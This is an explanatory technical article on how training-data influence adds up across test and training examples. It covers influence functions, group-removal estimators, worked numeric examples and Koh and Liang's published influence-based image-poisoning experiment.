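# How training data influences many test examples at once, in data poisoning and core-set selection

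## What it means for training data to influence many test examples

Training data influence is the change in a model's performance when part of its training data is removed. Researchers estimate it to trace a bad prediction back to mislabelled data, put a price on data, or find examples that an attacker has planted. Most of this work measures the effect of one training example on one test example. Joint influence is the effect of training data on a whole set of test examples, and it matters in both data poisoning and core-set selection. An attacker who poisons data changes or adds training examples to raise the loss on some set of inputs. Core-set selection means choosing a small subset of the training data to stand in for all of it, with the aim of keeping the loss on a set of inputs low.

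The basic measurement takes two rounds of training. Train a model on all n training examples and record its loss on one test example t (the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse). Then take out one training example z, train again, and record the loss again. If θ stands for the parameters of the full model and θ₋z for those of the model trained without z, the influence of z on t is

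I(z, t) = L(t, θ₋z) − L(t, θ)

A positive value means that the loss rose once z was gone, so z was helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, call this leave-one-out influence and trace it to work on regression by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. To get joint influence, replace the single test example with a target set T, the test examples over which one measures the effect, and let L(T, θ) be the total or average loss on that set:

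I(z, T) = L(T, θ₋z) − L(T, θ)

### Two kinds of target set

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two kinds of target set. The first is a specific subpopulation of the test distribution, as when an attacker wants a classifier to fail on one kind of input. The second is a representative sample of the entire distribution. Core-set selection needs this second kind, as does indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower accuracy across the whole distribution.

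In both cases, the examples in the set usually represent others that nobody has collected. The average loss on a hundred photographs of old women is an estimate of the expected loss on all such photographs, and joint influence on the hundred is an estimate of influence on the whole subpopulation. The estimate becomes less reliable when someone searches through many training sets for the one that gives the lowest or highest loss on those hundred photographs.

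Whether a training example seems influential can depend on the target set. Suppose that removing an example raises the average loss by 1 on a subpopulation that makes up 2% of inputs and does not change the loss on the rest. The average loss over the full distribution weights each subpopulation by its size, so the example's joint influence on a representative sample is about 0.02, which is easy to miss. On a target set drawn from the subpopulation, its joint influence is 1.

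### The influence function

Retraining once for every training example takes far too much compute for most models. The influence function estimates the same quantity to first order without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it from robust statistics into modern machine learning, and the paper's derivation is as follows.

1. The trained parameters θ minimise the average training loss, so the gradient of that average is zero at θ.
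2. Give example z a little extra weight ε and train again. At the new minimum, the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient of z's own loss must come to zero.
3. For small ε the parameters move only slightly, by some amount Δ. Near θ, the gradient of the average loss grows in proportion to the move: it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z).
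4. Each example carries weight 1/n in the average. Removing z therefore amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which gives Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).
5. A small move Δ in the parameters changes the loss on t by about ∇L(t)ᵀΔ.

Put together, these steps give

I(z, t) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training gradient ∇L(z) describes how z pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less, because the other training examples constrain the parameters less there. The test gradient ∇L(t) then converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign and no 1/n because it gives the effect of adding weight to z. *Training-Set Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh, 2022) uses the form above, in which a positive value means that z is helpful.

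The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex training loss and a model trained to the minimum. Neural networks don't reliably meet any of these conditions. Their Hessian may have no inverse, and the usual remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal. With that correction, Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small convolutional network that had not finished converging. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, later recovered influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training process, without restrictive convexity assumptions. A harder problem, shown by Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, is that two training runs that differ by a slight reweighting of the data can drift apart,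 which makes the predictions less accurate as training continues.

### Adding up over test examples

When the target quantity is a total loss, joint influence equals the sum of the influences on each test example:

I(z, T) = I(z, t₁) + I(z, t₂) + … + I(z, tₘ)

Influence is additive over test examples when it is measured by retraining. The total loss of each model, original or retrained, is a sum over test examples, so the difference between the two totals is the sum of the differences on individual examples. This holds regardless of convexity, convergence or the size of the change, as long as the same two models are used for every test example. For average loss, the sum is divided by m, the number of test examples. Accuracy works the same way because it is an average of ones and zeros, but it has no useful gradient, so estimators use the loss or some other smooth score.

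For the influence function the result is just as exact. The test example enters the formula only through ∇L(t), and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. One can therefore average the test gradients first and apply the formula once:

I(z, T) ≈ (1/n) [average of ∇L(t) over T]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The joint estimate is the sum (or average) of the estimates for single test examples, so its error is exactly the sum (or average) of their errors.

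Averaging the gradients of a thousand test examples first means computing one product with H⁻¹ instead of a thousand. Koh and Liang approximate each product with an iterative method, because forming and inverting H for a model with p parameters takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for a large network. They then multiply the result by each training gradient. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It replaces the test gradient with a "query gradient", the gradient of any single number computed from the model, such as the loss on a target document. The training gradients do not depend on the query, so one can store and reuse them for the next target.

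Methods that don't use the Hessian can save computation in the same way. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, computes metagradients, which are gradients of a trained model's performance with respect to a training choice, here the weight of each training example. It differentiates backwards through the entire training run, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of test queries. Computing separate influences for k queries takes k passes.

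Chen and colleagues arrange these influences in a matrix with a row for each of k test queries and a column for each training example. Summing the rows gives each training example's joint influence on the queries and takes a single pass. Recovering the individual rows from a few combinations of them is hard, and the paper shows how to do it approximately with fewer than k passes. Test examples with large influences dominate a plain sum, so anyone who sums over a target set is choosing how to weight its examples, knowingly or not. SPELL, one of the paper's two methods, rescales the rows by their estimated length so that every query counts about equally. A target set can be weighted in a similar way, and additivity still holds as long as the weights stay fixed.

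Because training involves chance, two runs on identical data usually produce different models, so researchers often average influence over many runs. These averages add up over test examples just as measurements from a single run do. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identify training examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement across runs without necessarily changing its mean, but summaries other than the mean may not add up over test examples. For example, the spread of the total loss across runs is not the sum of the spreads for single test examples, because losses on different test examples tend to rise and fall together from run to run.

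### Adding up over training examples

A separate question is whether the influences of several training examples add up to their group influence, the effect of removing all of them at once. In the matrix of Chen and colleagues, this additivity over training examples means adding along a row, whereas joint influence means adding down a column.

The influence function is also additive over training examples, because its formula is linear in the training gradient. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) states that the estimated influence of a subset on test loss is the sum of the estimated influences of its points. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation, and the exact effect of retraining need not be additive. For example, removing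 one of two identical training examples may change little, because the other remains, whereas removing both can change a great deal. The sum can therefore be a poor approximation for groups of similar examples.

Even the estimate stops being additive over training examples if the target set changes with the group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* gives the example of self-loss, the loss on the removed examples themselves. A group's self-influence includes each member's effect on every other member, so splitting the group in two and adding the self-influences of the halves omits the effects between them.

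### A worked example

Estimating a mean is simple enough to work through by hand. The training data are ten numbers, eight of them 0 and two of them 10. The model has one parameter, θ, and the loss on a number z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to the mean, 2. The target set has two test points, 0 and 4, and the loss on each is ½ · 2² = 2.

The gradient of the loss on a number z is θ − z, and the second derivative H is 1. If we remove one of the 10s, whose training gradient is 2 − 10 = −8, the influence function predicts that θ will move by −8/10 = −0.8. The test gradients are 2 for the point at 0 and −2 for the point at 4. Multiplying each by −0.8 gives influences of −1.6 and +1.6.

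Retraining on the nine remaining numbers gives their mean, 10/9, or about 1.11. The loss on the point at 0 falls from 2 to 0.62, and the loss on the point at 4 rises from 2 to 4.17.

| Removing one 10 | Test point at 0 | Test point at 4 | Joint influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Retraining | −1.38 | +2.17 | +0.79 |

Each row adds up exactly. The individual estimates are reasonable, with the right signs and errors of 0.22 and 0.57. But the predicted effects cancel when summed and their errors don't, so the estimate wrongly suggests that the removal doesn't matter overall.

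The influence function assigns a joint influence of zero to every training example, including the 0s, because the test gradients 2 and −2 average to zero. They cancel because the two test points also have a mean of 2, so the trained model is already at the best value for the target set, and moving it in either direction increases the total loss. The actual joint influence comes entirely from the curvature of the test loss, which a first-order estimate omits. Something similar can happen in practice with a representative target set if a simple model has so much data that its parameters are nearly the best ones for the test distribution. The average test gradient is then close to zero even though the influences on individual test examples are not.

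Heo and colleagues propose an estimator that keeps the curvature of the target loss. In this example, it adds ½ · 0.8² = 0.32 to the estimated influence on each test point, which gives −1.28 and +1.92, for a joint influence of +0.64. The remaining gap of 0.15 arises because θ actually moves by 0.89, not 0.8.

### Where the sum over test examples fails

The worst group's loss is a common target that is not a sum. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines worst-case group accuracy as a model's lowest accuracy on any of several groups. For losses, the minimum becomes a maximum. The two test points in the example can serve as two groups, each with a starting loss of 2. Removing a 10 raises the worst loss by 2.17, to 4.17, while the joint influence on the total was 0.79. The difference arises because the improvement at the other test point does not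 affect the worst loss. Removing a 0 instead raises θ to 2.22 and the worst loss by 0.47, this time at the point at 0.

The maximum group loss is a weighted sum of the group losses, with all the weight on the worst group. Influences add up as before while the weights stay fixed, but not when removing training data changes which group is worst, because all the weight then moves to that group.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, avoid this problem with a smooth maximum. They average each training example's attribution scores within each group of validation examples, then combine the averages, giving more weight to groups on which the current model has a higher loss. They then remove the training examples with negative combined scores. On a task of labelling faces as old or young, this raised the accuracy of the worst group from 56.7% to 75.6%. The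 weights are based on the model's losses before any removal, so the method is a local approximation of the worst-group target. In the mean example, where both groups start with the same loss, the weights would be equal and every training number would again have a first-order score of zero.

Adding up the most damage an attacker could do to each test point separately can overstate, but never understate, the most damage one attack could do to all of them together. Suppose an attacker may delete one training number and wants to raise the loss. For the test point at 0, the best choice is to delete a 0, which raises the loss by 0.47. For the test point at 4, it is to delete a 10, which raises the loss by 2.17. These gains sum to 2.64, but they require different deletions, and a single deletion can raise the total loss on the two points by at most 0.79. The influences of any one deletion do add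 up across test points, but the best gains may not, because each can come from a different deletion. Published success rates therefore depend on whether test points are attacked separately or together. In their main experiment on altered training images, Koh and Liang attacked each test image with its own altered training set. The same gap is the reason for collective certificates, which are proven limits on how many predictions one poisoning can change at the same time.

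Some ways of valuing data give up additivity on purpose. Many data valuation methods treat training examples as players in a cooperative game, where the value of a group is the accuracy of a model trained on that group alone. The usual way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a player's average contribution over the groups it could join. One of its defining axioms is linearity, which means that the scores for two games add up to the scores for the combined game. If each test example has its own game, this amounts to additivity over test examples. In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) argue for a different solution, the core, which requires that every group of players receive at least what it could earn by itself. Where that is impossible, the least core minimizes the largest shortfall. Among the payments that achieve this minimum, Yan and Procaccia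 choose the one with the smallest sum of squares.

A toy case shows how linearity fails. Suppose there are two training examples, A and B, and two test examples. A model gets the first test example right whenever A is in the training data, and the second only when both A and B are. For the first test example alone, the core gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. For the second alone, the core allows any split of 1 between them, and the split with the smallest sum of squares is ½ each. These scores add up to 1½ for A and ½ for B. If both test examples are instead scored in one game, whose value is the number of correct answers, the total is 2, and A must receive at least 1 because training on A alone gives one correct answer. The split with the smallest sum of squares is then 1 each, rather than 1½ and ½.

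Yan and Procaccia do not consider this much of a loss, because anyone who wants scores for the entire test set can define the game on the entire test set from the start. This works for a target set fixed in advance. It is less convenient for someone who wants to score test examples once and regroup them later, because each new target set requires solving for the scores again. The accuracies still add up over test examples, so the stored results of training can be reused. In exchange, the core offers a guarantee about groups of training examples, which matters if the scores are to serve as payments that no group of data suppliers has reason to refuse. In Yan and Procaccia's experiments with limited computing budgets, the core identified valuable and harmful training data at least as well as the Shapley algorithms they tried. But Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like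 Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated those experiments and found the sampled version of the least core difficult to apply because it was sensitive to important characteristics of the learning problem.

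## Removing groups of training points: does the sum of influences predict the result?

The sum of the influence-function estimates for a group's members may differ from the actual effect of retraining without the group. Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang compared the two in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. Ranking groups by the sum gave nearly the right order, but the sum was often far from the actual size of the effect.

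### The test on constructed groups

The experiment used logistic regression, a linear classifier whose regularised training loss has a single minimum, so retraining on the same examples always gives the same model. The five datasets were hospital readmission records (20,000 examples), spam and ordinary emails (4,137), photographs of dogs and fish (1,800), handwritten digits (55,000), and sentences classified by whether they say that a chemical causes a disease (24,177).

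Removing a random tenth of a large dataset hardly changes such a model. To make the test harder, Koh, Ang and colleagues built most groups from examples with something in common: a feature value, a cluster, a class, or a large positive (or large negative) influence on one test example. They also included random groups. They used 1,700 groups for each dataset, except the digits, which had somewhat fewer, and the groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They then retrained the model without each group and recorded the change in a test example's prediction, in its loss, and in the loss on the removed examples (the self-loss).

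The Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing groups was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical orderings. The absolute and relative errors could still be large. The predicted effect usually had the right sign but was too small. For groups whose removal lowers the test loss, however, the sum of influences did not reliably underestimate the effect.

Those figures are for one test example at a time, but the paper also has two case studies that measure the joint influence of naturally occurring groups on whole test sets. In the chemical and disease data, 28 hand-written rules supplied the labels, and each group contained the examples labelled by one rule. The predicted effects of removing the groups had a rank correlation of 1 with the actual effects found by retraining. Each rule could give only positive or only negative labels, so a rule that helped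 on the positive test examples hurt on the negative ones. Koh, Ang and colleagues measured influence on the positive and negative test examples separately, because adding the two together would have hidden these opposite effects.

In the other case study, 380 crowdworkers had written 392,702 sentence pairs for a language task, and each group contained the pairs written by one worker. The rank correlations were lower, 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the genre of the test text. Workers who improved performance on some genres tended to lower it on others, and the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The classifier was weak (50.4% accuracy with three possible answers), so the findings about workers may not apply to better models.

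### Why the sum is usually too small

Removing a group of training points takes both its gradients and its curvature out of the training loss. The influence function accounts only for the gradients, because it uses H, the Hessian of the full training data, which still includes the group's curvature.

The one-step Newton estimate recomputes the Hessian without the group. Newton's method approximates a function by a quadratic and jumps to the quadratic's minimum. One such jump on the remaining data, starting from the full model, gives

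Δ ≈ (1/n) (H − H_S)⁻¹ × (sum of ∇L(z) over the group)

where H_S is the part of H that the group S contributed. With less curvature left, the remaining data hold the parameters less firmly, so they move further. If the loss is quadratic, the Newton estimate of the parameters is exact. On the real datasets where Koh, Ang and colleagues tried it, it was close to the retraining result, with more error on the hospital records. It is expensive because every new group needs its own inverse.

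In the mean-estimation example from the previous section, the training data are eight 0s and two 10s, so θ = 2. Removing both 10s leaves only 0s, so θ falls to 0, a change of −2. Each 10 has a gradient of −8, so the influence function estimates a change of −16/10 = −1.6. The Newton estimate divides by the curvature of the eight remaining numbers instead of all ten, which gives −16/8 = −2. Retraining without one 10 at a time and adding the two effects gives −1.78. This is closer than the influence function's estimate because each retraining drops one example's curvature, but not the curvature of both at once.

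The effects on the two test points, 0 and 4, are as follows.

| Removing both 10s | Change in θ | Test point at 0 | Test point at 4 | Joint influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence functions | −1.6 | −3.2 | +3.2 | 0 |
| Sum of leave-one-out effects | −1.78 | −2.77 | +4.35 | +1.58 |
| Newton estimate, put into the loss | −2 | −2 | +6 | +4 |
| Retraining | −2 | −2 | +6 | +4 |

The table also reproduces the exception that Koh, Ang and colleagues found. Removal raises the loss at the test point at 4 by more than the influence function predicts, and lowers the loss at the test point at 0 by less than it predicts. The reason is again the missing curvature of the test loss, which for a convex loss makes rises bigger and falls smaller. The missing curvature in the training data makes both bigger, so the two errors add up for rises and partly cancel for falls.

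Leaving the group's curvature in the Hessian makes the estimate of θ too high by 0.4. This causes errors of 0.8 in opposite directions at the two test points, which cancel when summed over the target set. The other error comes from the curvature of the test loss, which adds 2 at each point and so accounts for the entire joint influence of 4.

Koh, Ang and colleagues note that influence functions underestimate the effect of removing data but overestimate the effect of adding it, which is what poisoning usually does. Adding two more 10s to the example moves θ from 2 to 40/12, a change of +1.33, whereas the influence function predicts +1.6. The new points add curvature, which makes the parameters harder to move.

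### When the ranking survives

In the mean example, the true change from removing k of the n numbers is the influence function's estimate multiplied by n/(n − k). This factor is the same for groups of equal size, so the estimates rank their effects on θ correctly even when every magnitude is wrong. The ranking can be wrong for groups of different sizes. For example, removing one 10 and removing four 0s have predicted effects of equal size, −0.8 and +0.8, but the true changes are −0.89 and +1.33.

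Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give much the same explanation for real data. In linear regression, the true effect of removing one example is its influence-function estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fit at that example depends on the example itself. Logistic regression has a close equivalent. If most examples have similar leverage, the estimates are too small by about the same factor, so their order is right. But on a dataset of cat and dog photographs, they found that different ways of choosing the groups gave very different relationships between predicted and actual effects, and even the ranking was wrong.

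When a model has many parameters, ignoring the group's curvature can also make the predicted change point in the wrong direction. Koh, Ang and colleagues constructed an example with 120 points in 60 dimensions. They picked the pairs of training points for which the influence function and the Newton estimate disagreed most about direction, then solved for a test point that made the two sets of predictions nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the predictions had opposite signs. In a second construction, they removed only copies of single points. The sum of influences then always underestimated the actual effect, but by a different factor for each point, so a group with a low predicted effect did not necessarily have a low actual effect. Strong regularisation limits both problems by adding curvature that remains whichever points are removed. In their experiments, the correlation between predicted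 and actual effects generally rose with regularisation. Their theory still allows much worse rankings than they observed, and they left open the question of why the rankings are so accurate on real data.

A ranking is enough when the next step is to inspect the data or retrain. Someone looking for a bad batch of labels can start with the batch whose removal is predicted to help most, and someone with several candidate removals can test the top few by retraining. Other uses need the predicted number itself, including approximate cross-validation, machine unlearning (which tries to delete a person's data from a model without retraining), and estimating how many training points an attacker must control to raise the loss by a given amount.

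A high correlation may not be enough even when only the ranking matters, because it is calculated over all 1,700 groups and an auditor or attacker usually cares about the ones ranked highest.

### Searching for the most influential group

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study how to find the group of at most k examples whose removal changes a chosen quantity the most. There are far too many groups to try them all, so the usual greedy shortcut scores each example once by its influence function and takes the k with the highest positive scores. This would find the best group if influences were additive and the individual scores were correct, but Hu and colleagues prove that it can fail even in linear regression.

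One cause is leverage, which can make greedy selection pick the wrong example even when k = 1. A high-leverage example can have the largest true effect without having the largest influence-function score. In linear regression this is easy to fix, because dividing each score by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, gives the exact effect of removing that example alone.

The other cause remains after the repair, as a small example shows. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, by least squares to five points: two copies of (2, 5), two copies of (1, 0), and one point at (1, 13). The slope is 3, and we want to remove the two points that raise it the most.

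| Pair removed | Sum of influence functions | Sum of leave-one-out effects | True rise in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies of (2, 5) | 0.36 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| One of each | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Both copies of (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Both sums rank the three pairs in the reverse of their true order. A point's share of the curvature here is its x² divided by the total, so each copy of (2, 5) supplies 4/11. If only one copy is removed, the other keeps the slope from changing much. Removing both takes away 8/11 of the curvature, and the outlier at (1, 13) then pulls the slope up.

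Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They show that removing all c copies of a point has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always more than c and grows without limit as ch approaches 1. For the two copies of (2, 5), it is 4.67. For the two 10s in the mean example, where h is 1/10, it is 2.25, and multiplying it by −0.89 gives the true change of −2.

Conversely, removing either of two points alone may raise a prediction, while removing both raises it less than removing just one of them. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. It happens because removing the first point shifts the fit and changes the second point's error, so that removing the second point then lowers the prediction.

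An adaptive version of the greedy method removes the top-scoring example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again, and repeats. In the line example, it first removes a copy of (1, 0), because 0.30 is the largest single effect. After refitting, the best removal is a copy of (2, 5). The total rise is 0.83, compared with 0.67 for one-pass selection, but this is still well short of 1.33 because the first choice was wrong and the method never reverses it. Hu and colleagues prove that adaptive selection finds the best pair under cancellation if that pair includes the most influential single example, but under amplification it can fail at the first step.

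In their experiments, adaptive selection beat the one-pass method at every group size they tried, on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network that classified digits, but it requires refitting the model repeatedly. They chose a separate group for each test example and averaged the results, so the gains do not show how removing a single group would affect all the test examples together.

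### When examples can replace each other

Duplicates also cause trouble in models that have nothing to do with least squares. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, derive an exact formula for the gap between group influence and summed influence without assuming anything about the model. They imagine training on random subsets of the data, with each example included independently with probability p. Let f be some measure of success on the test data, such as the probability of the right label. The influence of an example is the average of f with the example included minus the average without it. The group influence of S is the average drop in f when all of S is deleted, and it equals

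p × (sum of the individual influences in S) − Σ (−1)^|S′| (p/(1 − p))^(|S′|/2) c(S′)

The second sum runs over every subset S′ of S with two or more members, and |S′| is the number of members in S′. The first term has a factor of p because an example can only be deleted if it was included. The Fourier coefficient c(S′) measures how much f depends on the combination of examples in S′ beyond what its smaller subsets explain. If all these coefficients are zero, influences add up exactly.

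Suppose two training examples are each included with probability p = 0.9, and a model gets a test example right when at least one of them is present. Each affects the result only when the other is missing, so its influence is 0.1, and the first term of the formula gives a drop of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Deleting both actually lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.99 to 0. The remaining 0.81 comes from the term for the pair, whose coefficient is −0.09.

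If the model needs both examples, each now has an influence of 0.9, the first term is 1.62, and the true drop is 0.81. The sum is therefore too small when examples can replace each other and too large when they depend on each other.

For larger groups, the gap can grow exponentially with the number of examples. In the case that Saunshi and colleagues use, the model classifies a test example correctly if more than half of a set of related training examples is present. Suppose there are 21 related examples and p is again 0.9. About 19 are usually present and 11 are enough, so deleting one lowers the chance of a right answer by only about 0.000006. Five such effects add up to 0.00003, but deleting five examples together lowers the chance by 0.0033, over a hundred times as much. Deleting 11 guarantees a wrong answer, although their individual effects add up to only about 0.00006.

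Whether the sum of influences predicts the result depends largely on what one measures. If the probability of a right answer rises along an S-shaped curve as more related examples are present, it levels off near 1, but its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) keeps rising in a straight line. Saunshi and colleagues show that influences on the log-odds then add up exactly. This may help explain why a linear formula works well for predicting a network's margin, a closely related quantity, from the list of its training examples.

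Their experiments with neural networks partly support this. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the best linear formula explained more than nine tenths of the margin's mean squared size. The fit was worse for test examples near the decision boundary, whose predictions are most likely to flip when the training data changes slightly.

### Corrected estimators

The rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins still adds up one term per example, but makes each term more accurate. It computes a Newton step for removing each example alone, then adds the steps. In logistic regression, this means dividing each influence function by 1 − h. In the mean example, it gives −1.78, which is the sum of the leave-one-out effects.

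Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two estimators using logistic regression on image, email and sound data, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training examples. One measure was the total loss on a set of test examples, which reflects joint influence. On every dataset and measure, the rescaled estimator's predictions were much closer to the results of retraining. The improvement was greatest when the model had about as many parameters as training examples, or more, because a single example can then supply much of the curvature in some direction.

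Rubinstein and Hopkins assume in their theoretical guarantee that the gradients and curvatures of different examples barely overlap. Near-duplicates violate this assumption. In the line-fitting example, the rescaled sums equal the leave-one-out sums in the table, so they still rank the pairs in reverse order. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting many similar examples, and Rubinstein and Hopkins say they do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

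*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares the full Newton step with the influence function for logistic regression on data with independent, normally distributed features. If k of n training examples are removed and the model has d parameters, the typical Newton error for a random group is about kd/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton estimate and the influence function is about (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n², which is larger by a factor of roughly √(d/k) + √(k/d). With a hundred times as many parameters as removed examples, the influence function's error is therefore about ten times as large as the Newton step's. For the worst possible group of a given size, the Newton step's advantage can disappear once k is much larger than d, because the Newton error and the gap between the two estimates then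 both grow as k²/n². The results assume that k and d are well below √n, and they concern error in the parameters, not in the test loss.

The estimator of Heo and colleagues corrects only for the curvature of the target loss. The correction is a sum over pairs of examples in the group, and a pair's term is positive when both examples push the model in similar directions. For two similar examples in logistic regression, they prove that the sign depends on the labels. Examples with the same label are redundant, while examples with different labels are complementary because together they help determine the boundary between the classes. When both 10s are removed from the mean example, the estimator gives a joint influence of +2.56, compared with 0 from the plain sum and +4 from retraining. The remaining error arises because the estimator does not update the curvature of the training loss after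 the removal.

### Tests on neural networks

Retraining a neural network can give different results each time, so researchers usually average several runs or replace retraining with something better defined. Heo and colleagues compared estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. Their estimator ranked groups substantially better than the plain sum of influences in all six. An earlier correction by Basu and colleagues, which refines the estimated parameter change to second order, had done poorly on non-linear models. Heo and colleagues attribute this to non-convex losses, for which the parameters may not vary smoothly with the weights on the data.

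When a group's summed influence is near zero, it may mean that no member of the group matters, or that members with large effects in opposite directions cancel out. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, use the variance of the individual scores to distinguish these cases, and find that the sum tends to be less accurate for groups with higher variance. Their estimator sorts the group's members into clusters, keeps the predicted parameter change from each cluster, and reweights these changes using the curvature of the group's own losses. It predicted changes in test loss better than the plain sum did.

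That study compared each method's predictions with the result of a local optimisation rather than full retraining. The optimisation starts from the trained network and reduces the weight on the group, with a penalty for changing the network's parameters or its outputs on the training data. The results therefore measure how well each method predicts a small adjustment to an existing network, and a network trained from scratch without the group may differ more.

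*DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) tests additivity over training examples in graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network from their features and links. It compares summed influences with the actual change in validation loss after retraining, for 100 random groups at each of several sizes. The correlation was slightly lower for groups than for single nodes, but stayed above 0.75 for groups of up to 200. Random groups are the easier case, though, because they seldom contain all of a cluster's members. Choi and colleagues also drew their groups at random, so neither result is much evidence about the coherent groups that Koh, Ang and colleagues built, or about groups found by deliberate search.

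The Linear Datamodeling Score, a common benchmark, rates an attribution method by how well its summed scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. Hu and colleagues point out that this builds additivity into the test, so a method may score well partly because it fits that assumption. A method could do well on random subsets and still miss the effect of a cluster of near-duplicates that matter only when all of them are removed.

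## One altered training image against thirty test images

Poisoning usually means adding or altering training examples rather than removing them. Koh and Liang adapted the influence function to alterations. In 2017 they used it to make a change too small to see in one training image. Retraining with the altered image flipped a classifier's predictions on 16 of 30 test images of the same dog.

### From removal to alteration

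Replacing a training example z with an altered version z′ amounts to removing z and adding z′, so the predicted change in the parameters is

Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)]

This formula also covers large or discrete changes, such as a different word or label, but Koh and Liang tested the attack only on images.

For an image, the attacker needs to know which pixels to change and in which direction. Let δ be the list of pixel changes. If they are small, the difference between the two gradients is about Mδ, where M is the matrix of derivatives of the training gradient ∇L(z) with respect to the pixels. Multiplying by the test gradient gives

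change in loss on t ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ M δ

The expression in front of δ is the pixel gradient, a list with one number per pixel. A positive number means that raising that pixel's value raises the test loss.

In the mean-estimation example, the training gradient is θ − z, so M is −1. The formula predicts that raising one of the ten numbers by δ raises θ by δ/10, which is exactly right. Altering a number, unlike removing one, does not change the curvature of the training loss.

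The attack starts from a training image and moves each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the test loss. It then retrains the model, recomputes the pixel gradient and repeats the process for 100 rounds. After each step, it pulls the pixels back so that they still round to their original 8-bit colour values. This keeps the change invisible, but it also means that saving the altered image as an 8-bit file would undo the attack.

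### Why only the top layer learns

Koh and Liang adapted Inception v3, a large pre-trained image network, to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 training images. They froze every layer except the top one. The frozen layers turn each photograph into a fixed list of features, and the top layer is a logistic regression on those features.

Training only the top layer was common practice in computer vision, and it suits the influence function. The top layer is a logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so the derivation's assumptions hold far better than they would for the full network. Retraining also takes little enough compute to repeat after every step. But the pixels still reach the top layer through the frozen layers, so computing M requires differentiating through the entire network.

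Those frozen layers magnify the alteration. In pixels, the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features that the top layer receives, they moved by about the average distance. A defender who inspects the features might therefore detect an attack that is invisible in the image.

### The results in 2017

The unpoisoned model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately. Altering one training image per attack flipped the prediction on 335 of them (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

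The attack on several test images at once used 30 pictures of the first author's dog in various poses and settings. Altering one training image to raise the average loss over all 30 flipped 16 of the predictions. That training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less sure of it than of any other training image, with a confidence of 77% compared with 90% for the next lowest. Such images are good ones to alter because their high training loss gives them a large influence on the model.

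The attack flipped 53% of the predictions, close to the 57% for separate attacks, but this comes from a single demonstration on one dog. The attack was also tuned to those 30 pictures, so the result does not measure how many new pictures of the dog the model would get wrong.

Koh and Liang expected the attack to be harder with more training data. The attack shifts the altered image in a direction along which the other training images vary little, so that the model overfits in that direction. They also noted that the method is mathematically equivalent to earlier gradient-based poisoning. Biggio and colleagues had attacked a linear classifier of handwritten digits in 2012, but their alterations worked only when they were obvious.

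### When test gradients reinforce or cancel

Influence is additive over test examples, so the pixel gradient for the average loss is the average of the pixel gradients for the 30 test images. An attack on all 30 does much damage only if those gradients point in similar directions.

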